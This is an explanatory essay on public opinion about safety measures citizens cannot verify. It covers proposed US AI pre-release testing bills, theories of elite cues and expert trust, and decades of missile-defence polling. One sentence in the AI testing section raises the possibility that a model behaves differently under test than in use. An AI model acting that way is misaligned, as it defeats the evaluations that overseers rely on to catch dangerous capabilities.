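# Public support for AI safety measures that citizens cannot check for themselves

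## How people judge a programme they cannot check

Governments, legislators and AI companies have proposed many measures to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, including safety tests before a model is released, outside audits, and legal thresholds above which developers take on extra duties. People answer pollsters' questions about these proposals, although hardly anyone outside the field can tell whether a given test or audit does what its backers say. Missile defence, nuclear agreements, surveillance and encryption posed the same difficulty earlier. All of these are technically opaque measures, meaning policies whose purpose citizens can understand but whose effectiveness they cannot check. Researchers study what people rely on instead to judge such measures, and whether it serves them well.

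### One test, and what a citizen can know about it

On 10 November 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers of powerful AI models to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, access to each model before its first release (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The NSA would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

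Congress is considering rival bills for independent testing of AI. Independent testing, which includes audits, is the examination of an AI model or its developer by a body the developer does not control. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) count three serious bills that would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require government approval before release. Another, the FRONTIER Act, would have independent verification organisations review developers (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

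A citizen with no technical training can judge much of the NSA proposal. She can decide whether she shares its aim, whether a delay of one or two months is acceptable, and what she thinks of the NSA given its record on surveillance. She can also object to the clause that allows a model to be released if the government's review runs late. But she cannot judge whether a month of examination would find a dangerous capability if the model had one. That depends on what the testers try, how well they draw out what the model can do, and whether the model behaves under test as it would in use. Gottheimer says that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. He may be right, but a voter without a clearance cannot compare the two kinds of tester to find out.

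### Cues, frames and trust

People who cannot check a measure often judge it by who supports it and who opposes it. An elite cue is a signal of where a prominent person or body stands on a policy, which people use in place of their own assessment. A party cue is an elite cue that works through the party of the person giving it. A Republican uses a party cue if he hears that Lawler sponsors the NSA review and takes this as a reason to think the review acceptable. He could as easily have heard that President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, which would have given him a party cue against the review.

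An expert cue influences people because they believe the person or body giving it is technically competent. For example, a professor of computer security might vouch for the NSA's methods. The same person can give both an expert cue and a partisan one. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is a Republican congressman and also a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence. If his support wins people over, a poll that only mentions his name cannot show whether his party or his expertise persuaded them.

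A frame is a description that changes what people weigh by stressing one consideration, such as protection, cost or jobs, and it works without any endorser. Without misstating the bill, a pollster could describe the NSA review as a check that keeps attackers with AI tools out of hospitals and water systems, or as a government permit that holds up American products for as long as two months.

Trust is the willingness to rely on a person or body without checking. It combines a belief about competence with a belief about motives, and people can rate the same body highly on one and poorly on the other. For example, someone may think the NSA is very good at finding flaws in software and still suspect that it would keep the useful ones secret.

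### What people take in and what they recall

The political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives an influential account of how cues and frames from Washington reach survey answers. According to the publisher's summary, people rarely hold fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead form a stated preference as each issue comes up. The model is called RAS, for receive, accept, sample, and the summary sheet *John Zaller's RAS Model* quotes its four axioms from the book. First, the more mentally engaged people are with an issue, the more likely they are to meet and understand messages about it. Second, they resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings only to the extent that they have the background information to notice the conflict. Third, what they have thought about recently comes to mind fastest. Fourth, they answer survey questions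 by averaging across the considerations, or reasons to favour one side, that are in mind at that moment.

Suppose a man who dislikes regulation hears on the radio that the NSA should examine AI models for weapons risks. If nobody has told him that this conflicts with the president's order, he has little reason to resist the argument, so he accepts and remembers it. A week later he hears that reviews will slow American firms, and he accepts that too. His answer to a pollster then depends on which argument he heard last. This model of opinion predicts that views on a new technical issue will be easy to change, and that a party divide will appear first among attentive people, who learn earliest which side their party has taken.

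There is decent evidence that survey opinions are soft. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) cites interviews with the same people six months apart, in which only 45% to 55% gave the same answer twice; about 30% would have done so by chance. The paper also analyses a 1987 study in which interviewers asked some respondents to say what came to mind before they answered questions on jobs, public services and aid to black Americans. On each issue, roughly three quarters showed some conflict or ambivalence. In May, one teacher wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools. However, coders disagreed on 10% to 15% of the cases they both classified, and a match between the thoughts people report and the answer they give does not prove that the thoughts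 produced the answer.

Zaller later narrowed his claims in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012). He holds that the core of the model is sound but that the book overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. Leaders cannot easily shape some attitudes, such as hatred of taxes and, in the past, fear of communism. Politicians also often take positions they expect voters to want, so part of what looks like leadership is anticipation. He credits the political scientist Gabriel Lenz with strong evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions but give those positions little weight when they vote. Polls could therefore consistently find a real majority for AI testing without any politician losing a seat for opposing it.

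### When a listener can learn from a speaker

Zaller's model describes how opinions form, but leaves open whether someone who follows a cue ends up with the opinion he would want. Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins took up that question in a 1998 book, *The Democratic Dilemma*. They consider a voter competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. Lupia (2004), in *Models from: The Democratic Dilemma*, starts from a California ballot with five competing initiatives on insurance, over which the campaigns spent more than $80 million. His exit poll compared well-informed voters with two groups of badly informed voters, those who had an endorsement to guide them and those who did not. He concluded that voters can be competent without knowing the details.

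Their formal model has a speaker, who may lie, and a listener, who must choose between two options. The listener is unsure which option is better for her, whether the speaker knows, and whether his interests match hers. Let *c* be her estimate of the probability that they share interests, and *k* her estimate of the probability that he knows which option is better. In the basic model, a knowledgeable speaker tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests are opposed to hers. Lupia shows that the speaker can then persuade her only if *c* is above one half and *k* is above zero.

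In the simplest case, the listener is certain that the speaker knows whether the NSA review works, and she starts with even odds that it does. She will hear "it works" with probability *c* if it works and 1 − *c* if it does not. After an endorsement, she therefore puts the probability that the review works at exactly *c*, so she learns nothing if *c* is one half.

Outside forces can lead people to believe a speaker even if they don't have a good opinion of him. Lupia and McCubbins consider penalties for lying, the chance that someone verifies the statement, and sacrifices the speaker visibly makes in order to speak. A review of *The Democratic Dilemma* gives the example of jurors, who believe witnesses they have never met because lawyers cross-examine them and perjury is a crime. In the simple case above, if the speaker is equally likely to share the listener's interests or oppose them, his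 endorsement leaves the listener's belief at 50%. If a checker replaces whatever he says with the truth half the time, the same endorsement raises that belief to 75%.

The FRONTIER Act would add pressures of this kind to AI testing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, points out that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of one whose work does not prove reliable in practice. A verifier would face this penalty only if somebody discovered that it was wrong.

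Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory experiment that paid subjects a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. Subjects took advice from someone whose knowledge and interests depended on hidden dice. Lupia and McCubbins also ran a telephone survey of 1,464 people about spending on prisons. Interviewers told some respondents that the conservative talk-show host Rush Limbaugh supported or opposed the spending, told others that the liberal host Phil Donahue did, and named no host to the rest. They then asked how much the host knew about the matter and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia interprets the results to mean that a source's effectiveness depends on perceived knowledge and trust, and that ideology matters through its effect on these. But a persuaded listener may still be wrong, because in the model someone with little other information chooses competently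 only when her beliefs about the speaker are correct.

### A novice and two experts

When speakers contradict one another, the listener has to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who faces two people claiming expertise. She has no opinions on the subject that she would rely on, and no time to become an expert. Suppose one researcher says the NSA's tests would expose a model able to help with a biological weapon, and another says they would miss it. Much of what they say is esoteric in Goldman's sense, meaning that the novice cannot establish whether it is true. Some of it, such as who employs them, is exoteric, meaning that anyone can check it.

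Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might still use to judge between two researchers. One is the argument itself. She may notice that one researcher rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, which Goldman accepts as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Smooth delivery is a worse sign, because a speaker can be coached. She can also ask how many other experts agree with each researcher, or look at how third parties rate them, which includes credentials. The licences under the FRONTIER Act would be such credentials.

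Outsiders can often get evidence of interests and biases more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. But interests can be hard to interpret. OpenAI has endorsed required third-party reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Audits cost a developer money and may delay its products, so the endorsement seems to go against the company's interests. Yet Saxena notes that the draft package from which the FRONTIER Act came would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and a developer might well want that. Hashim and colleagues write that by December none of the three leading bills displaced stronger state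 laws. To judge how much to discount OpenAI's support, a citizen would have to know which version the company had in mind and what it stood to gain.

The last kind of evidence, the experts' track records, may be the best the novice has. Only specialists can now predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether they were right. Likewise, people who cannot repair a car can see whether it runs again. Someone who keeps getting such things right evidently has knowledge that others lack.

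Safety tests fit this pattern badly. If the NSA cleared a model and an attacker then used it to build a weapon, the failure might become obvious to everyone. If nothing happened, the review might have removed a danger, or there might have been none to remove, and the public could not tell which. Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. Surgery is a common example, since a patient who recovers may never learn whether she needed the operation. For the general public, a safety test is close to a pure credence good, which weakens the evidence Goldman relies on most.

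Some philosophers don't think the novice's task is worth saving. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, agrees that novices are unlikely to settle the issue for themselves and doubts that they can reliably reach a better justified judgement when experts conflict. Goldman thinks novices can sometimes justify a choice, but that their position is often daunting.

### What an endorsement is worth

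Some arithmetic shows what is at stake in judging the endorser. Goldman uses Bayes' rule, under which the weight of a statement depends on a ratio: how likely the speaker is to make it if it is true, divided by how likely he is to make it if it is false. Let a citizen start with a 50% belief that the NSA review works. An endorser says "it works" 90% of the time when a measure works and 30% of the time when it does not. After the endorsement her belief should be

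(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%.

Suppose instead that the endorser has a stake in the measure, and says "it works" 90% of the time when it does and 80% of the time when it does not. The chance that the measure works, given the endorsement, becomes 0.45 / 0.85, or about 53%. The table also shows the chance if each endorser instead says that the measure does not work, assuming they always say one or the other.

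| Endorser | Says "it works" if it does | Says "it works" if it does not | Belief after "it works" | Belief after "it does not work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Interested | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |

Criticism from an interested party shifts citizens' views by seventeen points, compared with three for praise, so people are right to take notice when a company criticises its own product.

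Adding endorsers helps less than it seems to. A second discriminating endorser would raise belief from 75% to 90% if he judged independently, but would leave it at 75% if he merely repeated the first. Goldman proves that even a follower who copies only some of the time adds nothing, provided he is as likely to copy a mistake as a truth. An open letter with hundreds of signatures may therefore provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent judgements. Nine interested endorsers, each judging independently, would raise the citizen's belief to about 74%, slightly less than a single discriminating endorser would.

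The weakness of this calculation is that the 90% and the 30% are the citizen's own estimates, and she usually has little to base them on. A Democrat and a Republican who hear the same senator can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and still reach very different conclusions, because they disagree about when that senator would say such a thing. According to Zaller, few people make anything like this calculation when a pollster calls. It shows how much a cue should affect someone who holds those estimates, which may be very different from the cue's actual effect on opinion.

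### What polls and experiments can show

An ordinary poll asks everyone in a sample the same question and reports the answers. If 70% favoured the NSA review, we would know how this public answered this question that week, but not why. People who trust the NSA might favour the review more than others do, but trust might not be the cause, since party affiliation could explain both. The figure also depends on how the question is asked. Zaller and Feldman recall a Cold War survey in which 37% of one half of the sample would let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, and 73% of that half then said they would admit the communist ones. This is a wording effect, a difference in poll results caused by how a question is phrased or where it appears in the questionnaire.

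A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups different information or wording and compares their answers. Because the groups are random, a gap between them larger than chance would produce must come from the treatment. Lupia and McCubbins's survey on prisons uses this design, so it can show how naming Limbaugh affects opinion. It is less conclusive about why, because the researchers could randomly assign the host but not respondents' opinions of him. Most survey experiments also measure opinion within minutes, before any opponent has replied. Researchers test whether party cues outweigh information about the policy by varying both.

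In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policies whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate each feature's effect. One version of an AI test might have the NSA as examiner, a 30-day delay and Republican backing, while the other has a licensed private verifier, a 60-day delay and support from both parties. After many such choices, researchers can say how much the examiner's identity matters compared with the length of the delay. These estimates are averages, which can hide opposite reactions. If Republican backing attracts Republicans and repels Democrats in equal measure, the average effect is zero, and a reader who sees only the average will wrongly conclude that party backing doesn't matter.

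Campaigns often commission message tests, which are cheaper and compare arguments by how much respondents favour or respond to them. An argument can win such a test because people enjoy agreeing with it, even if it doesn't change their view of the policy.

An effect found with any of these methods for one policy, public or period may not hold for another. Many of the people Lupia and McCubbins surveyed about prisons could judge Limbaugh and Donahue from years of broadcasts, but few Americans could name anyone who tests AI models.

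## Missile defence in the United States, 1964 to 2026

Missile defence is the attempt to destroy an attacker's missiles before they reach their targets. American governments have proposed it under several names. In 1967 the Johnson administration announced a limited anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, and in 1969 President Nixon decided to go ahead with a version of it. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield based largely in space, which critics called Star Wars. President Clinton put off a smaller "national missile defence" in September 2000, and George W. Bush said in 2001 that he would push to deploy one at once. Since 2025 the Trump administration has been working on Golden Dome, a layered system meant to cover the whole country.

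It is hard to say whether a missile defence system would work. Stimmer notes in *Star Wars or Strategic Defense Initiative* that some people compare an interception to hitting one bullet with another, and that a large enough arsenal could overwhelm the defence. The system's value also depends on how an adversary responds, since the adversary may take it for preparation to strike first. Voters cannot check any of this, and only a real attack would test the system fully.

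### A defence that did not exist

*Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collected the questions and results of 74 national and five state polls from December 1945 to November 1985. Graham concluded that about 75% of Americans wrongly believed their country had a fairly effective defence against nuclear weapons.

In June 1964, the National Opinion Research Center, a polling institute in Chicago, asked Americans whether the United States already had anti-missile missiles "ready for action". Of those surveyed, 66% said yes, 6% said no, and nearly all the rest did not know. Asked to rate the country's defences against guided missiles from zero to ten, 74% chose six or higher. In 1968, another firm asked whether the country had anti-ballistic missiles ready, and 70% said yes. This belief persisted after the Cold War. *Public Supports Concept of Missile Defense* (Moore, 2001)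 reports a July 2000 poll by CBS News and the *New York Times* in which 58% thought the country already had a missile defence and only 28% knew that it did not.

The size of the error depends on the question, though. In April 1979 the pollster Louis Harris asked how effective "our military defense" was against a Russian missile attack, and 74% called it very or somewhat effective. Someone could give that answer because they trusted the threat of retaliation to deter an attack, without believing that the country had interceptors. In May 1985 the polling firm Sindlinger asked whether the United States could protect itself from incoming nuclear missiles, and 9% said yes and 57% said no. By then Reagan had spent two years arguing for a defence that the country lacked, which may explain some of the difference, but any awareness this created had faded by 2000.

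The mistaken belief that the country already had a missile defence makes polls on the subject harder to interpret. People who hold it may favour building a defence because they think it would improve the existing one, or oppose the spending because they see no need for a second system. Graham's collection does not show where people got the idea, but one early result suggests that they would have given it up if told otherwise. In December 1945, when interviewers began their question by saying that General Arnold and many scientists saw no real defence against a surprise atomic attack, only 11% said there was one.

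### Nine missiles in ten, or one in three

Interviewers in 1964 told people to imagine they knew a missile defence system's success rate, which voters in a real debate do not know. The interviewers supplied the rate and asked people to rate the system's desirability from −3 to +3. A 1968 survey asked a similar question. The table, based on figures in Graham, gives the share of people who chose the top rating and the share who chose any rating above zero.

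| Year | System around cities | Top rating | Any positive rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | No success rate given | 61% | 87% |
| 1964 | Stops "maybe nine out of ten" missiles | 67% | 89% |
| 1964 | Stops about one in three | 42% | 78% |
| 1968 | No success rate given | 48% | 68% |
| 1968 | Stops only one in two | 23% | 42% |

People clearly took the success rate into account. In 1964 a low rate reduced enthusiasm but left most people in favour, and by 1968 it brought positive ratings below half. Support was only slightly higher when people heard the nine-in-ten figure than when they heard no figure. Perhaps most of them had already assumed a similar rate, which would fit the widespread belief that the country had a good defence in place.

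But these answers are weaker evidence than they look. The same respondents rated every version in turn, so they could see that the interviewer expected the versions to differ. Other drawbacks had effects of a similar size. The share giving the top rating fell to 29% when people heard that the missiles might go off by accident, and to 42% when they heard that the radar might spoil their television reception. It was also 42% for a system that let two missiles in three through. People seem to have lowered their rating a little whenever they heard about a problem, rather than carefully weighing protection against drawbacks.

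### The scientists' case in 1969

Nixon's decision set off a public argument in which many scientists said the system, by then named Safeguard, would not work. The dispute is the best example in this record of experts campaigning against a technically opaque measure on the grounds that it would fail.

Most people knew little about the argument. In April 1969 Gallup asked people whether they had heard of the ABM programme and had an opinion about it, and asked only those who said yes to both whether they favoured it. Of the whole sample, 23% were in favour, 18% were against, and 59% had not heard of it or had no opinion. Harris asked everybody in the same month, after explaining the plan in two sentences, and found 48% in favour and 25% against. About half of the support Harris measured therefore came from people who might not have given Gallup an opinion.

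Graham reports that people with more than a college education began to move against the system in April 1969, moved more strongly in July, and eventually opposed it. He thinks the scientists' argument "seems to have carried the day" among them. The general public did not turn against the system until January 1971, when the issue was whether to spend more money on it. In a Harris poll that month, 15% wanted to increase spending on ABMs and 40% wanted to cut it.

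Zaller's model of opinion would predict this, since people who follow an issue closely are the first to hear new arguments about it. But the evidence is thin. Graham's essay gives no percentages for the highly educated, who must have been a small part of national samples of about 1,500. They would also have heard that the system was expensive and would hurt the chances of arms control, and by July 1969 the public as a whole had turned against higher military spending. So the scientists may have persuaded them, or may have given them a respectable reason for a view they were already forming.

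In April 1969 Harris read respondents the statement that many scientists thought the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system a mistake because it could not prevent the loss of millions of lives. 40% agreed, 28% disagreed and 32% were not sure. In the same interview, 60% agreed that the United States should have some ABMs because the Russians had already installed 66 of them, and 78% agreed that it is better to be over-prepared than caught short. The argument about whether the system would work had to compete with simpler ones that needed no technical judgement.

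Many of the people who wanted a missile defence also supported agreements to limit it. In September 1970, 69% favoured an agreement with Russia to limit ABMs. In 1972, 79% approved of the newly signed ABM treaty, which restricted both countries to very small systems.

### Star Wars and its opposite majorities

After Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983, polls found majorities both for and against his missile defence programme, sometimes in the same week. All the polls in this table are in Graham.

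| Date | Pollster | What people heard | For the system | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1983 | Harris | Spending "billions of dollars" on a laser-beam and particle-beam system in outer space | 36% | 58% |
| April 1983 | CBS/*New York Times* | Trying to develop a system that would destroy Russian missiles before they arrive | 67% | 25% |
| July 1985 | ABC/*Washington Post* | Opponents say that the weapons will not work, will cost billions and will speed up the arms race; supporters say they could guarantee protection | 41% | 53% |
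| July 1985 | Decision Making Information | Research on a defence may deter attack and reduce the risk of war, or may upset the balance of power and increase it | 67% | 30% |
| November 1985 | CBS/*New York Times* | A choice between developing Star Wars and negotiating a reduction in missiles | 33% | 53% |
| November 1985 | ABC/*Washington Post* | Reagan says the weapons are essential; should the country stop developing them if an arms reduction agreement depends on it? | 52% | 41% |

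Graham thinks support is higher when questions ask about defence in general than when they stress cost or nuclear weapons. That fits the first two pairs fairly well. Harris asked about paying for beam weapons, while CBS asked about trying to stop a Russian attack. Harris had also just read out a statement that the new systems could threaten mankind with "frightening space wars", and 72% had agreed.

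The CBS result of April 1983 is the more surprising of the two, because interviewers told people that some thought the system impractical, expensive and like science fiction, and two thirds still said that the country should try. Doubt about whether the system would work did little to reduce support when it was attributed to "other people" and the alternative was to make an attempt.

In the November pair of polls, ABC's question began with a party cue. It told people that Reagan called the weapons essential before asking whether to give them up, and a majority chose to keep them. The cue may be why the two polls disagree, but other differences in wording could also explain it. CBS presented negotiation as something to work for, while ABC asked whether the country should "agree to" stop, which may have sounded like giving in to the Soviet Union.

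We cannot tell from any of these pairs which phrase made the difference, because different firms interviewed different people and several things changed at once. Opinion was also changing. ABC asked its question from the table three times in 1985 with the same wording, and approval rose from 41% in July to 48% in October and 55% in November, around the time Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. That 14-point rise is about half the gap between the two firms in July.

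People disagreed about what it would mean for the system to work. In January 1985, 62% told CBS that such a system could work. When the *Los Angeles Times* offered a list of possible outcomes in November, only 10% expected a leakproof umbrella, 32% expected the system to reduce the number of missiles getting through, 22% thought it would never be effective and 24% were not sure. CBS asked that month whom the system was intended to protect, and 30% said the entire population, 28% said about half of it, 15% said less than a tenth, and the rest did not know.

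Because of this vagueness, pollsters could change people's answers through wording, whether or not they meant to. In September 1984 the research firm Abt Associates found 80% in favour of trying to build a defence against nuclear missiles and bombers. Support fell to 57% when interviewers described the system as "only partially effective", shooting down 90% and letting 10% through. In 1964 the same success rate, described as stopping "just about all" missiles, had slightly raised the system's ratings. The two surveys used different scales and were twenty years apart, so the comparison is rough. It still suggests that people who do not know what a good success rate would be can be swayed by how even an exact figure is described.

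Two 1985 polls on a system that would not protect the population differed even more. Sindlinger asked whether people would support Reagan's proposals if the system defended "only U.S. retaliatory missiles", and 61% said yes. Those results came from the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that pressed for a stronger American military. The Boston firm Marttila & Kiley asked about a system to protect only American missiles, key bases and Washington, D.C., "but not other areas", and 21% were in favour. Sindlinger's respondents had to infer that their own towns would be undefended.

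Politicians on both sides worried about the programme's name. Reagan disliked "Star Wars" so much that he said, "I wish I could catch the person that first gave it that name." Stimmer studied newspaper articles, congressional records, speeches and interviews with members of the political elite. She found that critics used the label to make the plan sound like fantasy, while most supporters avoided it or argued against it. Later it became so common that the public heard it as a plain description. Her sources show what politicians thought the name did, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. A poll that used "Star Wars" for half its sample and "Strategic Defense Initiative" for the other half could have tested this.

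### If scientists say it will not work

The best-known figures on how expert doubt affects public support for missile defence come from a CBS News and *New York Times* poll of May 2000. Interviewers first asked whether the United States should continue trying to build a missile defence against nuclear attack, and 58% were in favour and 28% against. They then presented respondents with several facts and suppositions, and Moore, writing for Gallup, published the results after each one.

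| Follow-up | Who heard it | Favour | Oppose | Unsure | Share of those asked who left their side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 58% | 28% | 14% | – |
| The country has already spent $60 billion | Supporters | 47% | 35% | 18% | 19% |
| Many scientists conclude that it is unlikely ever to work | Supporters | 25% | 56% | 19% | 57% |
| It would break the arms control treaty with Russia | Supporters | 28% | 52% | 20% | 52% |
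| It has a good chance of working against accidental launches | Opponents | 71% | 12% | 17% | 57% |

The pollsters put the negative follow-up questions only to people who had said they were in favour, and the positive one only to people who had said they were against. They then recombined the results, assuming that everyone else would have kept the same answer. The first three columns of percentages are therefore easy to misread as the whole public's answers to five different questions. *No Pressure From the People* (Mellman, Burns and Munger, 2000) quotes the 25% without mentioning how the results were combined.

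The last column, calculated from Moore's figures, shows that scientific doubt and reassurance each moved 57% of the people who heard them. Doubt took 33 points off support while reassurance added only 13, because there were twice as many supporters to lose as opponents to win over.

The poll was not a randomised experiment, and nobody heard a second question without new information, so we cannot tell how many supporters would have wavered simply because they were asked again. On an issue that few people follow, the number may not be small. The interviews that Zaller and Feldman cite had shown that people readily change their answers even when nobody has argued with them. The $60 billion question gives a rough idea of the number, since a fifth of supporters withdrew their support over money that the government could not get back. If about a fifth would have done so anyway, doubt about the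 system still accounts for much of the lost support, though less than the raw figure implies.

It is also unclear whether the scientists' expertise caused the drop in support. Breaking the treaty reduced support for the system almost as much, and voters need no technical advice to dislike that. Another problem is that the positive follow-up mentioned "accidental missile launches", so it gave opponents a more modest purpose for the system as well as a better chance of success.

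The larger weakness is that people rarely face the situation the interviewers described. The interviewers asked them to suppose that many scientists had *concluded* that the system was unlikely ever to work, and included no reply from scientists who disagreed. In an actual debate, supporters cite their own experts, and listeners are again in the position of Goldman's novice. ABC's poll in April 2000 came closer to an actual debate. Its interviewers mentioned the $60 billion and said that opponents thought the system would not work, would cost too much and could start an arms race. In that poll, 44% were in favour and 52% against, a smaller change from the CBS starting point, though ABC asked different people a different question. Moore warns that news does not reach the public as clearly as a fact read out by an interviewer, and the slow movement of opinion after 1969 supports his warning.

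Most Americans had given missile defence little thought in 2000. Gallup found that July that 11% were following the subject very closely, and that 53% wanted the government to spend the money needed to build a system, while 36% were against. In February 2001, Gallup explicitly gave people the option of saying they were unsure, and more than a third did. Support for research and possible development was 44%, and opposition fell to 20%.

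### Waiting for nineteen tests

People who cannot judge whether a missile defence works may still have views on how much testing it should pass. Mellman and colleagues asked about this in 2000. The Pentagon had scheduled 19 tests of the interceptor system, and the government was considering whether to decide on deployment after the first few. Of those polled, 62% wanted all 19 tests completed before the government authorised deployment, and 11% thought four were enough. In an April poll, after hearing arguments on both sides, 59% preferred to wait for the tests and 20% wanted a decision that year.

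Mark Mellman is a pollster who works for Democratic candidates, and his article appeared on the site of the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for agreements to limit weapons. He does not name a client for the polls. President Clinton, a Democrat, and most arms control groups favoured waiting, so both Mellman and the association had reason to like the result, but that does not make the numbers wrong. Finishing the tests had slightly more support among Republicans (64%) than Democrats (59%), which would be odd if people were only taking sides for or against Clinton.

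The poll also asked about a rule requiring the Pentagon to certify each year that the programme was making substantial progress before it got more money. Mellman and colleagues present this as a check by an independent body. Of those polled, 54% were in favour, 14% were against and 31% were undecided. Among people who wanted missile defence, 59% supported the rule. Supporters of a measure may welcome a check on it, perhaps because they expect the measure to pass the check.

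These answers show that people wanted testing, but they are much weaker evidence of how people would judge the tests. Respondents chose between four tests and the nineteen scheduled, and nobody had asked them to work out how many would be enough. A person who knows nothing about interceptors will sensibly choose the larger number, and would probably have chosen thirty over nineteen if the Pentagon had planned thirty. She also could not tell whether the tests would resemble an attack by an enemy trying to get past the system. She might suspect that they would not, since 68% in the same body of polling expected enemies to find a way round any defence within five to ten years.

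The demand also put little pressure on politicians. When Mellman's firm asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country, 1% picked building a missile defence. Fifty-eight percent backed Clinton's decision to delay and 30% did not, but Mellman and colleagues expected the issue to have no effect on the election.

### Golden Dome

The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, which promotes the ideas of the president who proposed SDI, now sponsors the most prominent polls on missile defence. In its November 2025 survey, 68% of respondents favoured Golden Dome and 26% opposed it.

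Published accounts differ on what those 68% supported. Breaking Defense's *Poll finds increasing support for international engagement, Golden Dome spending* (2025) reports that they supported increased spending on Golden Dome. The Reagan Foundation's *Peace Through Strength* (2025) reports support for "spending to develop" a homeland missile defence system. The foundation's press release, *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan, Ukraine*, reports support for developing the system and does not mention spending. The Star Wars polls of 1983 show why these should not be treated as the same thing. All three accounts describe Golden Dome as a defence of the homeland. If the survey question did too, it stated the system's purpose, and questions that did so usually got favourable answers in the earlier debates.

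The foundation repeated its survey after the 2026 midterm elections. Pollsters interviewed 2,508 adults from 4 to 12 November, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). The Reagan Foundation's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) reports majority support for investing in Golden Dome, expanding weapons production and modernising the nuclear arsenal. The survey's advisory board includes the head of the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body for the companies that would build much of such a system. Sponsors do not usually invent results, but they do choose the questions, and this sponsor would have less interest in asking, as Mellman did, whether to wait for tests.

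Party loyalty probably matters more now than it did in 2000, because Golden Dome is so clearly one president's project, but it cannot explain all of the support. Even if Republicans had made up half of the 2025 sample and all of them had said yes, more than a third of the other respondents would have had to agree to produce the overall result. In the same survey, the Reagan Foundation (2025) found that only 36% approved of another Trump project, renaming the Department of Defense the Department of War, while 59% disapproved. The new name had the approval of 58% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats. Support for Golden Dome therefore went well beyond the people who support the administration's Pentagon policies in general.

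Some of the support for Golden Dome might disappear if pollsters put Trump's name in the question. Polling on Iran hints at this. RealClearPolitics points out that in its 2026 survey the foundation asked about "military actions" against Iran without mentioning the president, and 45% approved. In the same month, Reuters and Ipsos asked about Trump's handling of Iran, and 26% approved. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the gap is a reason to poll Golden Dome both with and without his name. Trust in the armed forces, which would operate the system, has also become partisan. In 2026, 58% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in the military. The overall figure was 41%, down from 70% in 2018.

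Few of the 68% who supported the programme can have known much about it. Breaking Defense noted at the time that its details and costs "remain guarded". An opinion column by a supporter, The Blaze's *America needs to understand Golden Dome before it's too late*, claims that most citizens have no idea what the system is or what threats it addresses. The column cites no survey, but the claim is an awkward one for a supporter to make when the programme polls so well. Its author worries that opponents will explain the system to the public first, which is reasonable given that in 2000 a single sentence from an interviewer could halve support for missile defence.

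A survey experiment could measure how much of this support depends on the belief that Golden Dome would work. Researchers would tell one random group that the system stops nine missiles in ten, tell a second that it stops one in three, and tell a third nothing about its success rate. They could then ask everyone what rate they had expected. None of the polls described here did this, and the 1964 survey, which came nearest, gave both rates to the same people. If support in the third group matched support in the first, as the 1964 results suggest it would, then people who say they support missile defence mostly assume that it would work.

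## Nuclear agreements: the Iran deal and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

In an arms agreement, governments accept limits on their weapons and usually get something in return. The agreement is worth little unless someone would catch a government that broke it. Citizens can decide whether they want another country to have nuclear weapons, but they cannot judge whether inspectors would notice a hidden programme to build them.

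On 14 July 2015, Iran reached an agreement on its nuclear programme with the United States, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council, and Germany. CISSM's *Assessing the Iran Deal* (2015), a survey report from a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, lists the main terms. For 15 years, Iran would not enrich uranium above 3.67%, a level useful for nuclear energy but below the 90% usually needed for a weapon. It would cut its stock of low-enriched uranium by 98% and, for ten years, store two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In return, other governments would lift or suspend the sanctions they had imposed over the programme, and would reimpose them if Iran broke the terms.

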